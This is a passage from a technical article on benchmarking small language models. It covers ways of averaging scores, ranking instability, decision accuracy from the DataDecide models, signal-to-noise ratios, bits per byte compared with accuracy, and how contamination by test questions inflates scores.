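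Averaging by category keeps five common-sense tasks from outweighing one reading task, but it can give a single task too much weight. BoolQ is the only reading task here, so it makes up a third of the result, and TinyLlama leads by 3.4 points despite scoring lower in the other two categories. There is also no agreed way to divide tasks into categories.

Mean rank and win rate don't reflect how far apart two models score. TinyLlama's 0.2-point lead on MMLU, which could easily be luck, counts as much as a large lead would if no other model scored in between. *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) points out that a low win rate can mean either that a model is weak or that the tasks conflict.

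A model's rank also depends on which other models are in the table. OLMo-1B's average rank of 13.4 puts it ahead of TinyLlama, at 13.6, by a total of two places over the ten tasks. Suppose we added three models that score between 51.3% and 63.6% on BoolQ and below both models on every other task. Each would push OLMo-1B down one place on BoolQ without changing any of TinyLlama's ranks, so TinyLlama would take the lead.

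The choice of method can matter far more than it does for this pair. When Qian and colleagues tested six Norwegian models, changing the rescaling, the averaging and several other settings together largely reversed the ranking.

### Averages inside a single task

An MMLU score is already an average across 57 subjects, and the two main authorities on testing small models compute it differently. Biderman and colleagues say it is correct to average over all 14,042 questions, because MMLU's official script does. Gu and colleagues follow Meta's practice for Llama 3 and average the 57 subject scores, because they think this better represents the range of fields.

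Professional law, with 1,534 questions, makes up 11% of the question average and less than 2% of the subject average. A model that is 10 points worse at law than at everything else loses 1.1 points under one method and 0.2 under the other. In general, the question average minus the subject average equals

cov(n, a) / n̄

where n is the number of questions in a subject, a is the model's accuracy on it, cov is the covariance of the two across subjects, and n̄ is the mean subject size, 246 questions. The two averages come apart only if a model does better or worse on large subjects than on small ones. A small model that guesses in every subject gets nearly the same score either way.

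Gu and colleagues say that the choice between averaging over questions and averaging over subjects usually makes little difference. The gaps they measured were 1.6 points at most, which supports their view over Biderman and colleagues' warning of a difference of several points. Neither method can be called the correct one. Averaging over questions gives a smaller standard error, and averaging over subjects stops one large subject from counting six times as much as a typical one.

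Other tasks have no official subjects, so an uneven score is harder to notice. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, looked for hidden groups of questions in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, using the harness and 36 models. For each model, they grouped questions on which its predicted probabilities were similar, and measured its accuracy on each group. They then gave group i the weight

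pᵢ ∝ wᵢ exp( −((aᵢ − μ) / b)² )

where wᵢ is the group's share of the questions, aᵢ is the accuracy on it, μ is the overall accuracy and b is a typical spread between groups. Their measure, Harmony, is the entropy of these weights divided by its highest possible value. It is close to 1 if the groups are of similar size and accuracy, and close to 0 if one group dominates.

When Uzunoğlu and colleagues removed questions that were too similar to others, accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ but often changed by a statistically significant amount on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. But a low Harmony doesn't always mean that the average is misleading. If a model is equally accurate on two groups that hold 90% and 10% of the questions, the average equals its accuracy on each group, yet Harmony is only 0.47.

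### Tasks as voters

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare a multi-task benchmark to an election, whose limits economists have studied for decades. Each task is a voter and each model is a candidate. Zhang and Hardt distinguish benchmarks that average scores, as most tables of small models do, from those that use only each task's ranking of the models, such as HELM with its win rates.

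For rankings, they adapt a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950. Suppose tasks may rank three or more models in any way at all. Then no method of combining the rankings into one can meet all of these conditions:

- If every task puts model A above model B, the overall ranking does too.
- No single task always decides the overall order.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each task orders those two.

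Win rates break the last condition. In Zhang and Hardt's example, nine tasks rank models A, B and C, and then a model D joins:

| Tasks | Ranking before | Ranking after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

Without D, A and B each win 10 comparisons and C wins 7. With D, B wins 19, A wins 16 and C wins 9. (Zhang and Hardt print 17 for A, an error that doesn't affect the result.) Adding D puts B ahead of A, although the order of A and B on each task hasn't changed. B gains more wins because it beats D on all nine tasks, while A beats D on only six.

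Majority voting between pairs of models doesn't produce a ranking here. A beats B on six tasks, B beats C on seven, and C beats A on five, so each model loses to one of the others on most tasks.

The theorem doesn't apply to average scores, because adding a model to a table can't change the gap between two others. But averaging assumes that a point on one task is worth as much as a point on another. Zhang and Hardt test this assumption by mixing random labels into a task. This pulls every model's score towards chance but, on average, doesn't change their order, so they argue that it shouldn't affect the overall ranking. But it does, because the noise narrows the gaps between models on that task. For OLMo-1B and TinyLlama, replacing 20% of BoolQ's labels with random ones would shrink the 12.3-point gap to about 9.8, and OLMo-1B would then have the higher average.

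They then searched for the mixture of noise that most disturbs each benchmark's ranking. On the six-task Open LLM Leaderboard, this mixture reversed the order of 54% of all pairs among the top 100 models. On GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of similar language tasks, it reversed 11% and 12%. The more the tasks differed in which models did better, the less stable the ranking was. This correlation was 0.96 for benchmarks that average scores. For win-rate benchmarks, where the researchers instead added the most disruptive set of weaker models, it was 0.61.

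Part of this trade-off follows from arithmetic, since changing the weights cannot alter a ranking on which all the tasks agree. The 54% is also a worst case, because the search could randomise 99% or more of a task's labels, which is nearly the same as deleting it. When at least half of every task's labels had to stay, the figure fell to 13%. The lower figure is a better guide to how much reasonable people's rankings might differ, but on a table of 100 models it still means more than 600 reversed pairs.

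Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, object that Arrow's theorem assumes voters may hold any combination of preferences, while real benchmarks have structure. Majority voting gives a consistent ranking if, for example, the models can be arranged in a line so that each voter has one favourite and ranks the others lower the further they are from it.

Their voters are measures such as accuracy, speed and answer length, not tasks. On HELM's version of MMLU, this condition held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they tried. They also found majority circles in 51 subjects and, in 44, a case where adding one model reversed the order of two others. More accurate models are often slower, so accuracies on ten language tasks should conflict less than these measures do. Nobody has run the same check on the tasks that developers use for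 small models.

### The case for averaging

Quirks of individual tasks can cancel out in an average, just as errors from the choice of questions do. One prompt may happen to suit TinyLlama and another OLMo-1B, but these advantages should even out over enough tasks.

*STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for programs that analyse tables of data, includes a proof that if two benchmarks each use N independent datasets of the same kind, the expected disagreement between their rankings shrinks exponentially as N grows. The rate depends on the closest pair of models, and if they are very close, the disagreement shrinks too slowly to be of much use. OLMo-1B's ten leads have a standard deviation of 4.6 points, mostly because of BoolQ. With that much variation, confirming a true gap of 0.24 points between the models would take roughly 1,400 tasks.

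More tasks do help in practice. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) took nine benchmarks of recent strong models, left out one at a time, and tried to predict which of two closely ranked models would score higher on the omitted one. Predictions from the other eight benchmarks were right more often than predictions from four.

The strongest argument for averaging is that models that score higher on one task tend to score higher on others. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 base models on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models, then the combination that captures the most of what remains, and so on.

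The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three about 97%. The first was a weighted average of all eight benchmarks, so a plain average measures something close to it. The next two mainly reflected mathematics and programming. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found a similar pattern in a much larger table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Using two components gave the best predictions of missing scores, and 131 of the benchmarks correlated positively with the first.

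If most of the variation in scores lies along one direction, the exact task weights hardly matter for models whose scores are far apart. Llama-3-8B beats Pythia-1B on all ten OLMES tasks, so any average with positive weights ranks it first.

### Does the common factor hold among models of similar size?

The models in Ruan and colleagues' study range from small ones to some with 70 billion parameters or more. Larger models do better on nearly everything, so size alone could produce a strong common factor. A developer choosing between two 1-billion-parameter models needs to know how much of that factor remains when size is equal.

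The closest large-scale evidence comes from Kearns, who fitted a curve of score against parameter count for each of the 19 BBH subtasks and then correlated the residuals. Correcting for model size in this way lowered the average correlation between subtasks from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first component's share of the variation from 62% to 49%. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, two typical subtasks rank 27% of model pairs in opposite orders before the correction and 33% after it.

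A common factor remains after Kearns's correction, but it is weaker. The correction removes only the effect of parameter count, so differences in training data and training length can still raise or lower all the scores together. The subtasks are also too hard for most small base models.

Li's table allows a rough check of how scores on different tasks relate across seven models of nearly equal size. All 15 pairs of tasks correlate positively, with an average correlation of 0.81. But much of this comes from the two SmolLM models, which had far more training than L20-Edu-135M and beat all the older models on every task. Among the other five models, the correlation between ARC-Challenge and LAMBADA is about zero, compared with 0.50 across all seven. L20-Edu-135M is the best of the five at the science questions in ARC-Challenge, while OPT-125M is the best at LAMBADA, which tests predicting words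 in novels.

Five or seven models are too few for a firm estimate. According to *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), Perlitz and others advise using at least ten, because correlations from smaller sets depend heavily on which models are in them. Still, one would expect this drop if a common factor mainly separates well-trained models from poorly trained ones.

Averaging can also make a common factor look stronger than it is. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a study of tests for AI agents, found that the first component explained 67.1% of the variation between benchmark averages but only 32.0% of the variation between the benchmarks' individual tasks. Some of the difference is noise, which averaging should remove, but some is real variation in what each system can do.

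Tasks may rank models differently partly because models are better prepared for some tasks than others. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, report that even benchmarks aimed at similar skills give contradictory rankings. When they fine-tuned every model in the same way on a benchmark's own training data before testing it, the rankings agreed better. Testing after fine-tuning measures how well a model can learn a task, which is useful to someone who plans to fine-tune it. It doesn't show which model is better as released, and it adds a training run for each model on each task.

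## Which scores and settings rank small models most reliably?

Choosing a training dataset by comparing small models works only if larger models trained on the same datasets would rank in the same order. Decision accuracy measures this as the share of model pairs that rank in the same order in small-scale and large-scale tests, so guessing gives 50%.

### The DataDecide models

Measuring decision accuracy requires training large models on every candidate dataset, including those a developer would normally reject. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) did this in *DataDecide* for 25 datasets, including web collections such as C4 and FineWeb-Edu, along with filtered and mixed versions. For each dataset, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds per size, for a total of 1,050 models. Each full run used 100 training tokens per parameter.

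The researchers averaged three full 1-billion-parameter runs on each of the 25 datasets to decide which dataset was better in each of the 300 possible pairs. The score was the average cloze accuracy on the ten OLMES tasks. A ranking of the 150-million-parameter models got about 80% of the pairs right. Each of these small models took only about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter model, because training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, and the small models had fewer of both.

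Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a curve through results at several model sizes and extending it to 1 billion parameters. None gave better decisions than ranking at a single size with the same compute. In principle, curves can show that one dataset will overtake another, which a single-size ranking can't. The curves crossed often, but the researchers found it hard to tell real crossings from noise.

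The compute needed for useful predictions varied widely by task. ARC-Easy gave useful predictions with about 100,000 times less compute than the target models needed. Predictions based on BoolQ were hardly better than guessing until they came from 1-billion-parameter models partway through training.

### Signal and noise

A task can fail to rank models because their scores are too close together or because each score is too unstable. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured both problems on 30 benchmarks, including some in mathematics and programming:

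signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score

noise = standard deviation over the last checkpoints / mean score

signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise

The highest and lowest scores come from different models trained with similar amounts of compute, while the noise comes from neighbouring checkpoints of one training run. If the two means are about equal, they cancel, and the ratio is the gap between the best and worst models' scores, measured in standard deviations of the checkpoint scores.

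HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge show why both signal and noise matter. Among models trained with about as much compute as OLMo 2 1B, the two tasks spread the models about equally, with a signal of 0.180 on HellaSwag and 0.193 on ARC-Challenge. But the noise is 0.005 on HellaSwag and 0.021 on ARC-Challenge, so the signal-to-noise ratios, computed before rounding, are 39.8 and 9.4.

Over the last 30 checkpoints of one 1-billion-parameter model, ARC-Challenge scores spanned 1.7 points, or about 20 questions. Two training datasets that produce models with similar scores could therefore swap ranks depending on which checkpoint a developer tested.

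Heineman and colleagues tested whether neighbouring checkpoints can substitute for repeated runs by training ten models with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Tasks whose scores were noisier between checkpoints were also noisier between runs (R² was 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). Developers can therefore use checkpoints to identify the noisy tasks. But the correlation doesn't mean the two kinds of noise are equally large, so developers can't use checkpoint noise as the error bar for a comparison between two runs.

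Across the OLMES tasks, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while signal alone and noise alone correlated only weakly with it. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) gives one reason low noise isn't enough. Right-or-wrong scores vary most when accuracy is near 50%, so a four-option task on which every model guesses shows less noise than one on which models get half the questions right.

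The researchers tried about 20 measures of signal and kept the one that predicted decision accuracy best, which could have inflated the correlation. The inflation is probably small, because the relative standard deviation predicted decision accuracy almost as well.

A bigger limitation is that the ratio depends on which models a developer compares. Among the 1-billion-parameter DataDecide models, the ratio is 21.0 for ARC-Easy and 11.8 for HellaSwag. Among released models with the compute of OLMo 2 1B, which trained on far more tokens, it is 7.9 for ARC-Easy and 39.8 for HellaSwag. Papers also define the ratio differently. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a study of Portuguese models, divides a model's mean score by its standard deviation, so its ratios aren't comparable with these.

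Using more questions doesn't always make rankings more reliable. A sample of 1,000 ARC-Easy questions had a higher decision accuracy than all of MMLU. Keeping only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios raised MMLU's decision accuracy by 2.6 points. Heineman and colleagues suggest that a low ratio may also be a sign of faulty questions. Of the 20 MMLU subjects with errors in at least 5% of the questions checked for MMLU-Redux, 10 were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, since about seven would be expected by chance.

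*Olmo 3* (2025) used the ratio to choose its own tasks. It dropped BoolQ because models usually swung between predicting the more common answer and the less common one. It also replaced samples of 1,000 questions with full test sets where possible, and reported one noisy programming test separately to keep its noise out of the average.

### Accuracy compared with bits per byte

Bits per byte can measure how well a model predicts the correct answer to a question:

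bits per byte = −log P(correct answer | prompt) / (ln 2 × bytes in the answer)

Lower scores are better. In the invented puddle example, "the water evaporates" has a log-likelihood of −12 and 20 bytes, so its score is 12 / (0.693 × 20), or 0.87 bits per byte. For English text, this is the per-character figure that acc_norm uses, converted to bits and with the sign reversed. But acc_norm compares the correct answer's figure with those of the wrong answers, which bits per byte ignores.

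Heineman and colleagues used the 150-million-parameter DataDecide models to predict the order of the 1-billion-parameter ones. They did this once with each task's usual score, which is accuracy for all the single tasks below, and once with bits per byte. The ratios in this table come from the 1-billion-parameter models:

| Task | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte |
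|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 93.0% | 93.0% | 21.0 | 64.6 |
| MMLU | 89.0% | 92.0% | 9.8 | 35.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.3% | 95.0% | 6.6 | 44.8 |
| HellaSwag | 74.3% | 95.3% | 11.8 | 14.9 |
| PIQA | 73.3% | 72.7% | 4.2 | 8.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.7% | 65.7% | 5.5 | 41.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 65.7% | 82.7% | 2.1 | 24.2 |
| Social IQa | 55.0% | 80.0% | 5.5 | 48.0 |
| WinoGrande | 49.7% | 75.0% | 4.6 | 3.6 |
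| BoolQ | 47.7% | 62.3% | 1.5 | 64.8 |
| Average of 30 tasks | 77.0% | 83.7% | 10.0 | 31.5 |

Bits per byte raises decision accuracy by 21 points on HellaSwag and by 25 on Social IQa. On PIQA, accuracy drops from 73.3% to 72.7%, a difference of only two pairs out of 300. Many of the 25 datasets are variants of one another, so gaps of a few points in the table may be due to chance.

The 30-task average ranks 77.0% of pairs correctly with the usual scores, fewer than ARC-Easy, MMLU or ARC-Challenge alone, probably because it includes tasks far too hard for small models. The average of the six mathematics tasks ranks only 42.3% correctly, which is worse than guessing.

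But each row covers only one task. ARC-Easy's 93.0% measures how well the small models' ARC-Easy scores predict the order of the large models on ARC-Easy. The table doesn't show how well they predict the large models' average across all 30 tasks, which a developer who cares about all of them would need to know.

Checkpoint noise also makes the average less reliable. With 60-million-parameter models, the 30-task average got 62.2% of pairs right when the researchers used only the final checkpoints. Averaging the last five checkpoints of both the small and the large models raised this to 77.3%. This requires a few more test runs but no further training.

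The same limitation applies to the bits-per-byte column. The paper's formula uses the same score at both model sizes, so HellaSwag's 95.3% appears to mean that bits per byte at 150 million parameters predicts bits per byte at 1 billion. That would not show whether it also predicts accuracy, so a developer who wants higher accuracy needs a different test.

DataDecide tests how well small models' scores predict the accuracy of larger ones. Magnusson and colleagues found that small models' answer probabilities predicted more than 80% of the accuracy comparisons on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag with 0.01% of the target compute, so answer probabilities do help predict accuracy on these tasks. In mathematics, however, they didn't help until the researchers used them as the target too. Heineman and colleagues' large gain on GSM8K, from 46.0% to 76.7%, may therefore be of little help in predicting which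 model will solve more problems.

The table also gives reason to doubt that the signal-to-noise ratio is a good way to judge bits per byte. Across the table's ten single tasks, the ratio's correlation with decision accuracy is 0.73 when models are scored by accuracy but about zero when they are scored by bits per byte. BoolQ has the highest ratio in the last column but the lowest decision accuracy for bits per byte. Differences between models can be very stable at one size and still change at larger sizes.

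### Why the right answer's probability is more informative

Accuracy doesn't change when a model improves but still ranks a wrong answer first. In the puddle example, if the log-probability of "the water evaporates" rises from −12 to −7 but "frost" is still more probable, accuracy stays the same while bits per byte improves from 0.87 to 0.51. Over a thousand questions, two small models may differ in accuracy on only a few dozen, while nearly every question contributes to their difference in bits per byte. In Madaan and colleagues' repeated training runs, continuous scores had a higher signal-to-noise ratio than right-or-wrong scores on every benchmark compared, which fits this explanation.

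Continuity is only part of the reason. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation of accuracy step by step, using the harness's default settings and five families of models:

1. Take the log-likelihood of the correct answer.
2. Convert it to a probability.
3. Divide this by the total probability of all the listed answers, which gives the correct answer's share.
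4. Score 1 if that share is the largest and 0 otherwise.

After each step, they measured how closely each question's result correlated with training compute. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the start. Only about 40% did after step 3, and step 4 lowered the correlations further.

Much of the correlation with compute is therefore lost while the score is still continuous. Step 3 adds the wrong answers to the calculation, and their probabilities also change during training. If the log-probability of "the water evaporates" rises from −12 to −10 and that of "frost" rises from −6 to −3, the correct answer becomes seven times as probable, but its share of the two answers' combined probability falls from 0.25% to 0.09%. The Brier score, which is continuous but depends on these shares, didn't restore the correlation.

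Using the probability of the right answer in place of accuracy makes the score steadier because it leaves out the wrong answers, but the test is meant to measure whether a model can choose between right and wrong answers. A model can learn to expect words like "water" and "evaporates" in science questions without learning which answer is right.

One of the scores in DataDecide adds up the probabilities of all the answers, right and wrong, so assigning more probability to wrong answers can raise a model's score. At most small sizes, this score predicted the best dataset about as well as the probability of the right answer did. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that it may reflect a model's exposure to a task's subject matter. Measuring this exposure is useful if datasets that provide more of it also lead to better accuracy later, as they often do in this experiment. Above about a tenth of the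 target compute, however, accuracy tended to become the better predictor.

### The University of Oslo study

In October 2026, Qian and colleagues at the University of Oslo compared complete test setups, including the prompts, scoring and averaging method. They used the harness to test 26 models with 2 billion parameters each on 80 tasks in Norwegian, Finnish, French and Spanish. Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens in one language, and models for the same language differed only in their training data.

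Two of the setups ranked the six Norwegian models very differently:

| Setting | Setup A | Setup B |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | cloze | multiple-choice, with letters |
| Score | accuracy | probability of the right answer |
| Length adjustment | none | per character |
| Rescaling | from chance | z-scores |
| Average | by category | over all tasks |

Both setups used five solved examples and the best result from several prompts. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, was −0.6 between the two setups, so 12 of the 15 pairs of models changed order. The model trained on the web collection MADLAD-400 came first under setup A and last under setup B. Two models trained on machine-translated text moved from the bottom to the top.

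Each of these settings is common, but setup B combines them in an odd way for small models. If a model can't match answers to letters, the probability it assigns to the right letter mostly depends on how much probability it assigns to the answer letters overall. The researchers also chose this pair as an illustration from a very large number of possible setups, so two typical setups probably disagree less.

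To decide which settings to prefer, the study used three criteria:

- **Monotonicity:** a model's score should rise as training continues.
- **Non-randomness:** the best final score should be far above chance, relative to the noise over the last five checkpoints.
- **Ranking consistency:** the models should stay in the same order from one checkpoint to the next in the later part of training.

Qian and colleagues then compared setups that differed in a single setting and counted how often each option did better, averaged over the three criteria. They repeated the comparison with three larger models of 7 to 9 billion parameters:

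| Option | 2-billion-parameter models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 93% | 63% |
| Accuracy | 6% | 37% |
| Cloze formulation | 76% | 61% |
| Multiple-choice formulation | 20% | 38% |

For the 2-billion-parameter models, five-shot prompts did better than zero-shot prompts in 70% of comparisons. Using several prompts was better than using one, but it made little difference whether the researchers took the mean or the maximum. Dividing by answer length in characters did better in only 55% of its comparisons. Of the length adjustments, mutual information scored highest on non-randomness (66%) and lowest on monotonicity (18%).

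Accuracy works better as a score for the larger models than for the smaller ones, mainly because it rises more steadily during training. Its win rate on monotonicity is 9% for the smaller models and 53% for the larger ones. Size may not be the only cause, since the larger models had also trained on 6 to 15 trillion tokens. The researchers call the differences between the two groups suggestive because they tested only three larger models.

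### Stable rankings can still be wrong

A test can meet all three criteria without measuring reasoning or general knowledge, because the criteria measure how steady its scores are. For example, if one Norwegian dataset contained more news and another more forum posts, scores on a test of newspaper vocabulary might improve throughout training and keep the models in the same order at every checkpoint. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and describe their recommended setups as informative, not necessarily the most valid.

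Some options also have a built-in advantage in how far above chance they appear. The maximum over several prompts is higher than the mean even for a model that guesses. Answer probability has a similar advantage because the study sets its chance level at zero, and any model gives the right answer some probability. But this can't explain the whole result, since answer probability also won 92% of its comparisons on each of the other two criteria.

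It is unclear how far the recommendations apply to English, because the researchers could compare the cloze and multiple-choice formulations only in Finnish and Norwegian. However, Gu and colleagues' results on English tasks also favour the cloze formulation for weak models. TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC Early Stage Evaluation for LLM Training Competition* likewise reports that a variant of MMLU gave a much clearer signal than the lettered version for models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Tasks in other languages may take longer to become useful. In the Portuguese study, some tasks needed 755 billion to more than a trillion training tokens before the model scored clearly above the baseline.

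DataDecide's check is stronger than the Oslo criteria because it compares predictions with larger models' results. But the larger models take the same tasks, so any flaw in a task affects both the prediction and the result used to check it. HellaSwag scores depend heavily on recognising normal English, so predicting them well partly means predicting that skill. WinoGrande scores depend on it much less, but the task's decision accuracy at 150 million parameters is 49.7%, which is about chance.

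### Tests from 2026

Another group, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), has since tested a different score on the DataDecide models in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They had a large model, Llama 3.3 70B, write out reasoned solutions to the OLMES questions. They then measured how often the next token in these solutions was among each small model's five most probable guesses, giving common tokens more weight. With about 1/100,000 of the compute used for the 1-billion-parameter target models, this score put more than 85% of the dataset pairs in the same order as those models' accuracy did. Ranking the pairs equally well by small models' accuracy took about 10,000 times as much compute as using this score.

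This supports the case for continuous scores, because the target was ordinary accuracy. The figure is probably somewhat too high, because it comes from the best of 80 candidate scores. The researchers also found that no single score was best in every setting.

There is less evidence from outside language benchmarks. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) reports correlations of 0.81 to 0.85 between signal-to-noise ratio and decision accuracy, close to Heineman and colleagues' result. But it covers only five games, too few for a firm estimate. Its decision accuracy also measures whether a smaller sample of games gives the same ranking, with no change in model size.

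Training settings can also affect a ranking. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) examined how small models' learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters, affects how closely their dataset rankings match those of larger models. Runs with very low learning rates varied much less by chance.

These results don't show that continuous scores rank released models from different developers equally well. DataDecide models of the same size differ only in training data and seed. When Patel and colleagues ranked 18 reasoning models from six families on hard problems, the models' loss on web text had a rank correlation of 0.36 with their accuracy, while a combination of scores based on written solutions reached 0.81. However, the study didn't test base models on harness tasks, and differences between tokenizers may have weakened the correlation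 for loss.

Bits per byte reduces the tokenizer problem but may not remove it. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) disputes the common claim that the score doesn't depend on the tokenizer or its vocabulary size. The score can also be miscalculated. *TokEval* (2026) points out that a program that truncates a long document but divides by its full length will report a score that is too low. Accuracy has an advantage here because it compares the probabilities one model gives to different answers, without directly comparing probabilities between models.

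## Can training data raise the scores without making a model better in general?

A dataset can win a comparison of small models because it suits the benchmarks, even if it doesn't make a model better at anything else. This can happen in three ways:

- **Contamination:** the training data contains questions from the test itself.
- **Training on the test task:** the training data contains material of the same kind as the test, such as other exam questions with lettered answers.
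- **Selection by score:** a developer tries several datasets, filters or checkpoints and keeps the one with the best benchmark scores.

Nearly everyone regards contamination as a fault, though it often happens by accident. Many developers do the other two openly.

### Searching training data for test questions

The usual way to check for test questions in training data is to look for long word sequences that appear in both. OpenAI did this for GPT-3, and the harness has a decontamination option that uses the same method. According to EleutherAI's documentation, the option flags a question if any 13 words in a row also appear in the training text. It then reports a second score that leaves out the flagged questions.

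The user has to supply the training text, and most developers don't release theirs. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) examined 30 models and found that the developers of only nine had published enough for outsiders to judge the overlap between training and test data. Four of the nine, including OLMo and GPT-NeoX, had publicly released training data, and for the other five, the developers had published the methods and results of their own overlap checks.

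Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built an index for exact searches of 46 terabytes of text. They cut each test question into overlapping 50-character strings, one starting at each word, and computed

share found = strings that occur in the corpus / all strings

They called a question "dirty" if this share was at least 80%. The table gives the percentage of dirty questions in three collections: the Pile, on which EleutherAI trained Pythia; DCLM-baseline, the filtered web data of the DCLM project; and an unfiltered web crawl from January 2025.

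| Task | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | Web crawl, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 1.4% | 32.6% | 11.9% |
| ARC-Easy | 1.5% | 32.3% | 5.4% |
| MMLU | 13.2% | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| OpenBookQA | 10.8% | 15.6% | 14.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Social IQa | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| HellaSwag | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| WinoGrande | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

ARC and MMLU have high rates probably because people post these benchmarks' exam questions elsewhere. Research papers quote some OpenBookQA questions as examples. A language model sorted the matches in DCLM-baseline and classified 83% of the dirty questions as appearing with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format.

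Contamination rates can change suddenly from one crawl to another. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, a web page with results for newer crawls, lists rates of 0.7%, 74.2% and 7.3% for GSM8K in three crawls from 2025. A single page that reproduces the dataset could cause such a jump.

The zeros in the table do not rule out overlap, because a difference in capitalisation or punctuation is enough to hide a match. HellaSwag's how-to passages come from a public website, so a large web collection probably contains some of them. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) reports Meta's estimate that overlap might have added up to 14 points to Llama 3's score on HellaSwag and 8 on PIQA. Llama 3 had different training data, but the choice of matching rule may also explain part of the contrast with the zeros. *Evaluation data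 contamination in LLMs* (2024) proposes judging such rules by whether the questions they flag give models an advantage.

All these searches miss reworded questions. "Which property of air does a barometer measure?" and "What can you learn about the air from a barometer?" mean the same thing but share no long word sequence. LMSYS (2023), a research group that tests chat models, therefore proposed using a language model to find reworded copies. It reported significant overlap between widely used benchmarks and training datasets such as RedPajama. But finding reworded questions in training data doesn't show how much they raise a model's scores.

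### How much do test questions raise the score?

Bordt and colleagues measured the effect of exact copies by inserting test questions into the training data of small models. They mixed questions from seven tasks (ARC-Easy, Social IQa, WinoGrande, PIQA, BoolQ, MMLU and HellaSwag), kept 10,000 of them out of training, and inserted others 4, 12, 36 or 144 times at random positions. They also removed near-duplicates, so that a copy of one question wouldn't give away the answer to another. The models below had about 20 training tokens per parameter, which DeepMind's Chinchilla study had found to be the best use of a fixed amount of compute:

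| Model size | Not in training | 4 copies | 12 copies | 36 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 80.7% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 89.2% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 91.9% | 95.4% |

The paper's table lists 32 copies instead of 36. With four copies of each question in its training data, the 124-million-parameter model scored higher on those questions than the 350-million-parameter model did on new ones. Four copies raised the two largest models' scores by almost 16 points. Bordt and colleagues estimate that a single copy could add as much as 3 points, even though one copy of 10,000 questions is about 0.003% of the 774-million-parameter model's training text.

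As a rough estimate from these numbers, if a third of ARC's questions appeared four times each in the training data, a gain of 16 points on those questions would raise the whole score by about 5 points. If they appeared once each, the whole score would rise by about 1 point.

The estimate is probably too high for most current small models, because further training on other text makes a model forget the copies. Twelve copies still gave the 124-million-parameter model an 18-point advantage at 40 tokens per parameter, but Bordt and colleagues could no longer detect an advantage at 300. SmolLM2-135M was trained on about 15,000 tokens per parameter and L20-Edu-135M on fewer than 100, so a few copies would affect L20-Edu-135M's scores more. However, a longer training run may also include more copies, particularly if the developer repeats the data.

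The same happened in a larger model, a partly trained OLMo-7B. Four copies added 17 points on average, but 87% of that gain had disappeared after 13% of the remaining training. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment on forgetting and also found a large decline, but the effect of 144 copies remained statistically significant.

The effect of copied test questions also depends on when they appear in training. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. One model in each pair was trained on clean data, and the other on the same data with inserted texts, including test questions. Copies that appeared only in the first quarter of training had almost no effect on the final model. Copies confined to the last quarter had a stronger effect than copies spread over the whole run, whereas Bordt and colleagues found the strongest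 effect for questions repeated throughout training. In either case, developers who save exam-style data for the end of training can't rely on the model forgetting it.

### What do the models learn from the copies?

In Hubble models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of each inserted question was enough to raise accuracy on those questions for HellaSwag, PIQA and PopQA, a set of factual questions. The contaminated models did no better than the clean ones on other questions from the same benchmarks, apart from small gains on PopQA and in some HellaSwag settings, and they did worse on new WinoGrande questions.

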